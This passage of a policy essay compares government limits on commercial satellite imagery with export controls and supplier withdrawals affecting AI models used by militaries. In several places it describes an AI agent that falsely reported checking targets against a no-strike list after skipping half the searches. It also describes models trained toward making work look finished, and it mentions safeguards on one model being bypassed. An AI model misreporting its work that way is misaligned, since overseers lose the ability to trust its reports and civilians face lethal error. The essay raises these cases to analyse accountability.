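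A directive also needs a decision by the defence secretary if the reason is national security, or by the secretary of state if it is foreign policy. Neither may delegate the decision. Whoever makes it must describe the interest at risk and should restrict the smallest area for the shortest time. Delaying or blurring the pictures may be enough. If commanders feared for an air base in Kuwait, a proper directive might cover the base for two weeks, but would be unlikely to cover the whole Gulf until further notice.

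The commerce secretary must impose the directive at once but can raise objections with the president's national security adviser. The companies have almost no recourse, because the rules allow no appeal over the conduct of military or foreign affairs. Whoever orders the restriction therefore answers mainly to the president and other cabinet members.

The government has never formally used this power, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that this was because officials did not know how much liability the government might incur, and because news organisations might have sued under the First Amendment and won.

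### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

In October 2001 the Pentagon paid to keep commercial satellite images of Afghanistan from other buyers, though it could have ordered the same restriction. Ikonos, which the company Space Imaging had launched two years earlier, was the only commercial satellite able to photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. From 7 October, when the American bombing began, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive access to everything Ikonos collected in the region. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, put the contract at more than $1.9 million, plus $20 for every square kilometre of imagery delivered. At that price, one complete picture of Afghanistan would have cost about $13 million, much more than the exclusivity.

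The agency extended the deal in November and kept the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002, UPI (2001) reported. Newspapers and broadcasters lost a source they had relied on. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* reports that an association of news directors had promised to challenge shutter control in court the first time the government used it, but the government had issued no order to challenge. Space Imaging's representative told reporters that the deal was "a sound business transaction", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

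The public at least knew who had signed the contract and when it would expire. The purchase worked only because the agency had just one satellite's pictures to buy. It did not repeat the purchase when American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, because foreign companies were by then selling similar pictures.

In 2021, the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys satellite imagery for the government, revived the idea in a draft contract. The contract would let the office take all of a company's pictures of a "designated area" in a crisis and require the company to withhold them from the public permanently. "You take Caesar's coin, you play by Caesar's rules," one industry source told Breaking Defense. Others thought the Pentagon was trying to recover by contract what it had lost in the 2020 rules. Tillipman's criticism of military AI, that private deals replace rules Congress has debated, applies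 equally to this draft.

### Ukraine's access in March 2025

Ukrainian forces got much of their commercial imagery through an American government portal, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shares with more than 55 partner countries. After President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, the agency suspended Ukraine's access to the portal and told Breaking Defense (2025) that it was following the administration's directive. Industry sources said nobody had stopped the companies from photographing Ukraine.

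Ukrainian users received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", as Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* reported. Many of the pictures came from the American company Maxar, so it drew much of the anger. Maxar answered in a *Statement* (2025) that Ukraine was not its direct customer and that any disruption came from "another customer's individual decision".

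Maxar was right that the decision was the US government's. The president made it, the agency carried it out, and neither had to justify the effect on Ukrainian troops to anyone in Ukraine. Access returned on 12 March, a day after talks between the two governments ended the pause (Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*). An ally that uses an AI model through an American agency's contract could lose access in the same way, and the developer could truthfully say that it had changed nothing for its own customers.

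### Middle East imagery during the war with Iran

The 2026 limits on satellite imagery began as company decisions. On 6 March, a week into the Iran war, Planet Labs of San Francisco delayed the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. Planet and its competitor Vantor (formerly Maxar) both said no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

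On 4 April Planet told customers by email that it would withhold its images of the region indefinitely, including those it had collected since early March. In the email, which Columbia Journalism Review obtained, Planet said the government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor said it had received no explicit request and was applying its own long-standing policy. Either the government did not ask every provider, or the two companies described the same pressure differently.

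Planet restored pictures of nearly 800 Iranian sites in July, the BBC reported, but limits on imagery remained. They had spread across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed, according to a New York Times opinion video from November summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). At the end of that month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) noted that pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon help people assess harm to civilians.

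The government says it is worried that Iran could use the pictures to target American troops, which is a good reason for some delay. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, told Columbia Journalism Review that two weeks would solve the targeting problem and that he was not sure an indefinite hold would add anything. By May, there was no evidence that Iran had used American commercial imagery. It had its own sources, and the United States imposed sanctions that month on three Chinese firms for supplying it with pictures.

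Journalists, aid groups and researchers lost the most. Commercial images had helped reporters show within days that American forces had probably hit the school in Minab, while the Pentagon was still disputing it. Under the 4 April rule, Planet would have released such images only if it judged that the case deserved an exception. In May the Washington Post documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American bases, but it had to start from images that Iranian media had published. Its reporters checked 109 of the 128 images against images from a European civilian satellite (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*).

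Nobody in the government has had to answer for these limits. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Columbia Journalism Review, and the National Security Council did not reply. A formal directive would have required a named secretary, a stated reason and limits covering only the smallest workable area. A request needs none of these, and it can also reach Tier 1 companies, which no directive can bind. A request is also hard for a company to refuse. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses the images, calls the American government the companies' "biggest customer".

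Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) argues that companies alone should not make such decisions. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to supervise private activity in space, and the article proposes that states write wartime limits into licences or formal orders. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. A plan that only widened the government's powers would not fix the main fault, which is that officials can avoid the safeguards in the existing rules by requesting limits instead of ordering them.

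### Starlink near Crimea

A company can also affect a military operation without a request from its own government. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and lost their connection on the way.

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack. Isaacson withdrew this claim in September 2023. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, corrected it to say that Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that when the Ukrainians discovered this, they asked him to turn coverage on and he refused (The Daily Wire reprints the correction). Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major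 act of war".

Ukrainians who took part recall instead that the connection stopped abruptly 70 kilometres from the target, according to Euromaidan Press, which cites the news site Ukrainska Pravda. The two accounts may describe the same event, since an operator steering a boat into an area without coverage would lose the connection. In both accounts, Musk made the decision and the Ukrainian navy lost the use of its weapon.

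Musk explained the refusal in public a year later, but had no legal duty to do so. Microsoft made a comparable choice in 2025 when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. Learning of the limit during the mission harmed the Ukrainians most. If SpaceX had told them beforehand where coverage ended, they could have planned around it or modified the boats first, as they did afterwards. Likewise, armed forces could plan around a model's trained refusals if they knew about them before a mission.

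### Why pictures are easier to regulate than models

In all these cases somebody withheld a working service. None involved a faulty image, so the satellite record is a better guide to refusals and withdrawals than to alignment failures. The licence is more useful for alignment failures because it contains duties that the public AI contracts lack.

| Matter | Licensed imaging satellite | Frontier model in military use |
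|---|---|---|
| Responsible operator | Whoever ultimately decides what the instrument collects, even if others own the spacecraft or ground stations | Split between developer, integrator, cloud provider and department |
| Changes | The operator needs approval before changing any fact the licence relies on | A customer can fine-tune a model without a licence |
| Faults | The operator must report an anomaly within seven days | No published contract has such a duty |
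| Inspection | Commerce can inspect any part of the system at 48 hours' notice | Depends on the contract |

Congress could copy the seven-day rule for AI models, but it would need to decide what counts as an anomaly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anomalies include any significant deviation from a satellite's orbit or from the way it collects data. The licence records both, so an engineer can measure the deviation. Nobody has recorded the normal behaviour of a general-purpose model in that way. The agent's false report that it had checked the no-strike list would count as an anomaly only if its developer had already recorded how often it reported unfinished work as finished.

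An outsider can also check a satellite image against one from another satellite, as the Post's reporters did. To check a model's summary of a target file, someone has to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A second model may share the first one's faults, and the same model may answer differently if the analyst rewords the question. Still, being able to check a product helps only if people do so. Satellite images had shown for years that the building in Minab was no longer part of the base.

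How the product is supplied also matters. A satellite company delivers new pictures every day and can stop at once. An AI developer can do the same if it hosts the model itself, but not if a copy runs on a classified network.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The closest thing to a shutter order for AI came on 12 June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that afternoon ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

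According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. A satellite company can use a similar argument to get into Tier 1, where the government is not allowed to order it to stop, but only if another seller is outside the American licensing system. Commerce disclosed no specific threat. An anonymous White House official said export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

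The order also shows how hard it would be to apply the "smallest area" rule to a model. Planet can withhold images of specific coordinates and keep selling images of other places, such as Brazil. Commerce aimed its order at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no quick way to separate the two groups. An allied army using either model through Anthropic's own service would have lost access that evening.

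About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. Both models were back by 1 July. Lutnick signed that letter, whereas no one had signed the imagery limits, and lawyers had a formal order to examine. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, because export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner and Commerce's own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials acted after the models were in use, without formal tests or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous.

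In 1992 Congress gave the government the power to license satellites, but it has passed nothing similar for AI models. According to Just Security, the president cannot create a mandatory licence by executive order unless a law authorises it. Trump's June order on frontier models therefore set up a "voluntary" review before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, much as Planet had withheld its pictures.

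The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. Satellite companies can read in the rules which officials may interrupt their service and on what grounds, but AI developers and the armed forces that depend on their models cannot.

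## Precedents from software and cloud companies

Software and cloud companies have no equivalent of the satellite operators' licence. Their own contracts and staff usually determine what they refuse to do for an army, and occasionally a court does. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract, Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's service in 2025, and the spyware company NSO Group lost a lawsuit even though its customers were governments.

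### Google and Project Maven

Google signed its Pentagon drone contract in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's software identified and tracked objects in drone video, including thousands of hours of footage from Iraq and Syria. The company did the work through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used this arrangement to hide its role. Executives played the project down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to bring in $250 million a year.

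About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to withdraw from a Pentagon drone project, and some resigned. Google defended the work as "nonoffensive" because the software would not fly drones or launch weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Staff worried that once the military owned the software, it could make it part of a weapon (Fox Business, *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash*). Google's description was probably accurate, but it did not address that worry, because software that labels a truck in a video can still lead to a strike on the truck.

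On 1 June 2018, Google's head of cloud told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract when it ran out in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find replacements. Other contractors continued working on Maven, and one of them, Palantir, now supplies the Maven Smart System. There is little sign that Google's departure reduced the military's use of such software. It also did not make anyone newly answerable for errors such as a strike on a mislabelled truck.

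The staff's influence did not last. After Google signed its classified AI deal in 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage now looked limited. The 2018 protest did make Google explain a military contract to employees who could hurt it by leaving, but only after they had learned about the contract.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

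Microsoft sells software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to Israel's defence ministry. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had used its products to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service. Its reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, but they could not see how customers used Microsoft's software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in the government cloud that other companies provide.

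On 6 August the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. It reports that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

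Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The leaked documents describe daily contact between Microsoft engineers and the unit from early 2022. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told what the files were, but knew that they were audio and that the unit had run out of space to store them. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. If the source is right, some people at Microsoft had good reason to suspect surveillance, even if head office did not know about it.

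Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The company promises not to open customers' files in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers worked from its own accounts, internal documents and messages. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said the company had disabled certain subscriptions, and he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself.

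Smith worded his message more carefully than several news reports, which treated this as a finding that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms. Billing records can show how many terabytes a customer stores and in which country, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Microsoft acted on a strong suspicion, which seems reasonable for a company deciding whom to serve, though a court would want more evidence.

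The unit lost less than the announcement suggested. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that up to 8,000 terabytes of data had left the Dutch data centre soon after the Guardian's article, and that sources thought it might be going to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Amazon and Google hold Israel's main government cloud contract, and Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that they had agreed to much wider use of their services by the security forces than Microsoft had.

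Israeli officials said that the army had backed up the data and that its operations had not suffered. They would probably have said this even if it were untrue, but seven weeks was enough time to prepare. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the army from moving the work to one of the army's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

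Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* closed the inquiry in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. Microsoft had invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms, but the summary does not give the ministry's answer. The Decoder notes that the summary also omits the staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes the departure of the subsidiary's general manager in May directly to the review.

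The most relevant of the promised reforms is a change in how Microsoft oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, reported by Davies and Abraham (2026) in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. An engineer with such a clearance may learn what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. OpenAI relies partly on cleared engineers who work alongside American forces, so it needs to decide in advance what they may report if they see something wrong, and to whom.

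Microsoft enforced a usage policy against a military customer, but it did so more than three years after the reported storage began, and only because people with inside knowledge talked to journalists. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that companies may have to act as a check because courts tend to defer to governments on security. But Berger also asks where a company should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, the same objection might apply to an analyst's use of Excel. Berger suggests that companies publish clear rules in advance, and warns that security agencies may otherwise avoid private suppliers.

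### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people, and WhatsApp sued it in California.

NSO first argued that it shared the immunity of the states it worked for. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in 2021 because the immunity statute covers foreign states and their agencies, not private companies that sell to them. In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and Californian hacking laws and for breach of contract. The privacy group EPIC notes that the judge also penalised NSO for refusing to hand over evidence despite a court order.

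NSO also argued that its customers operated Pegasus, but WhatsApp's case concerned NSO's own role in developing and deploying it, as the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains. The argument might have worked for a company that had no further involvement after selling a tool. But according to court filings unsealed in November 2024, NSO had built a modified version of WhatsApp to send the attack through WhatsApp's servers, and a government customer only had to enter a phone number for NSO's system to do the rest. Hamilton could therefore rule on NSO's conduct without judging whether any government's spying was justified.

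In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, for the cost of responding to the attack, and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. Punitive damages have to bear some proportion to the compensation, and in October Hamilton reduced them to nine times that sum:

444,719 + (9 × 444,719) = 4,447,190 dollars

That is the final judgment reported in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO was more worried about the permanent injunction Hamilton issued in the same ruling. The injunction forbids NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In December she refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, which covers liability, damages and the injunction. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026),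 filed with ten other groups in May, supports WhatsApp. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp said that NSO was still targeting its users and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence came from one security engineer at its parent company, Meta, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO but did not explain in detail how. Hamilton refused on 16 October, saying that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had limited it for fear that spyware companies would learn how it catches them. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

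The plaintiff, WhatsApp, was also a large company whose servers NSO had misused, not one of the 1,400 people whose phones NSO had attacked. In the clinic example from the discussion of liability, the families of the patients killed could not bring a claim like WhatsApp's, because nobody broke into their computers.

### Operating a tool and supplying one

The NSO case suggests that a supplier takes on more legal risk when it carries out part of the harmful act itself. Having a government as a customer did not protect NSO. The contractor defence, which covers some suppliers to the American government, would not have helped a company working for foreign states. For AI companies, it therefore matters where a model runs.

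Suppose an allied army uses an AI agent to break into enemy networks, and the agent then breaks into a hospital's network in California. If the agent ran on the developer's servers, the hospital could argue, much as WhatsApp did, that the developer's own system had carried out the attack. If the developer had instead delivered a copy to the army's closed network, it could answer that it had not operated the agent. The developer might still be liable for careless design, but that is a different claim and usually harder to prove.

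This gives a cautious developer another reason to prefer a sealed network, where it cannot notice misuse. But Microsoft's experience suggests that a developer can notice some misuse without reading a customer's files. Microsoft could see that a customer was using an enormous amount of storage and AI services, and it could turn them off. A developer that hosts a model could similarly watch for large-scale surveillance, since processing the records of millions of people takes a lot of computing. Usage records are much less useful for detecting alignment failures. The agent that falsely reported checking two hundred targets against the no-strike list skipped half the searches, so its usage would, if anything, have been slightly lower than normal.

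A supplier's ability to withdraw also gives it limited influence over the outcome. After Google and Microsoft ended their part in work they objected to, Google's customer found other contractors and Microsoft's apparently moved its data, so the work probably continued. Withdrawal hurts the customer most when it has no substitute or no warning, as happened when Ukraine's drone boats lost Starlink. A supplier that can withdraw and has strong evidence of misuse deserves some blame if it keeps serving the customer, but being able to stop selling to an army does not give it control over what the army does.

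### Faults that nobody intended

In all three cases the technology worked roughly as its makers intended. Azure stored files and Pegasus broke into phones. The disputes were over whether anyone should have been using them that way, so the remedies were to end a contract, close an account or forbid an attack. These remedies would do little about a model that fails while an officer is using it properly.

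Maven's early software most resembles today's models, because engineers trained it on examples and it could mistake one vehicle for another. But it only labelled objects in video. A frontier model trained to complete long tasks can acquire something more like an aim that nobody wrote into it, such as making work look finished. A programmer can usually find and correct the faulty lines in ordinary software, but developers have no equally dependable way to remove a tendency that came from training.

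The hacking laws under which NSO was held liable are also a poor fit for such a fault, because they generally require an intentional break-in to a computer. NSO meant to get into the phones. If the army's agent attacked the hospital because of a quirk of its training, neither the army nor the developer intended the break-in, and the hospital would probably have to prove negligence instead.

A fault from training also differs from the Unit 8200 case in whether the supplier or the customer knows more. Unit 8200 knew what it was storing, and Microsoft's leaders say they learned of it from the press. With a fault from training, the developer may know about the problem while the unit using the model does not suspect it. Cutting off the unit's access would stop the fault from doing further harm there, but the unit would also need to know which earlier results to recheck.
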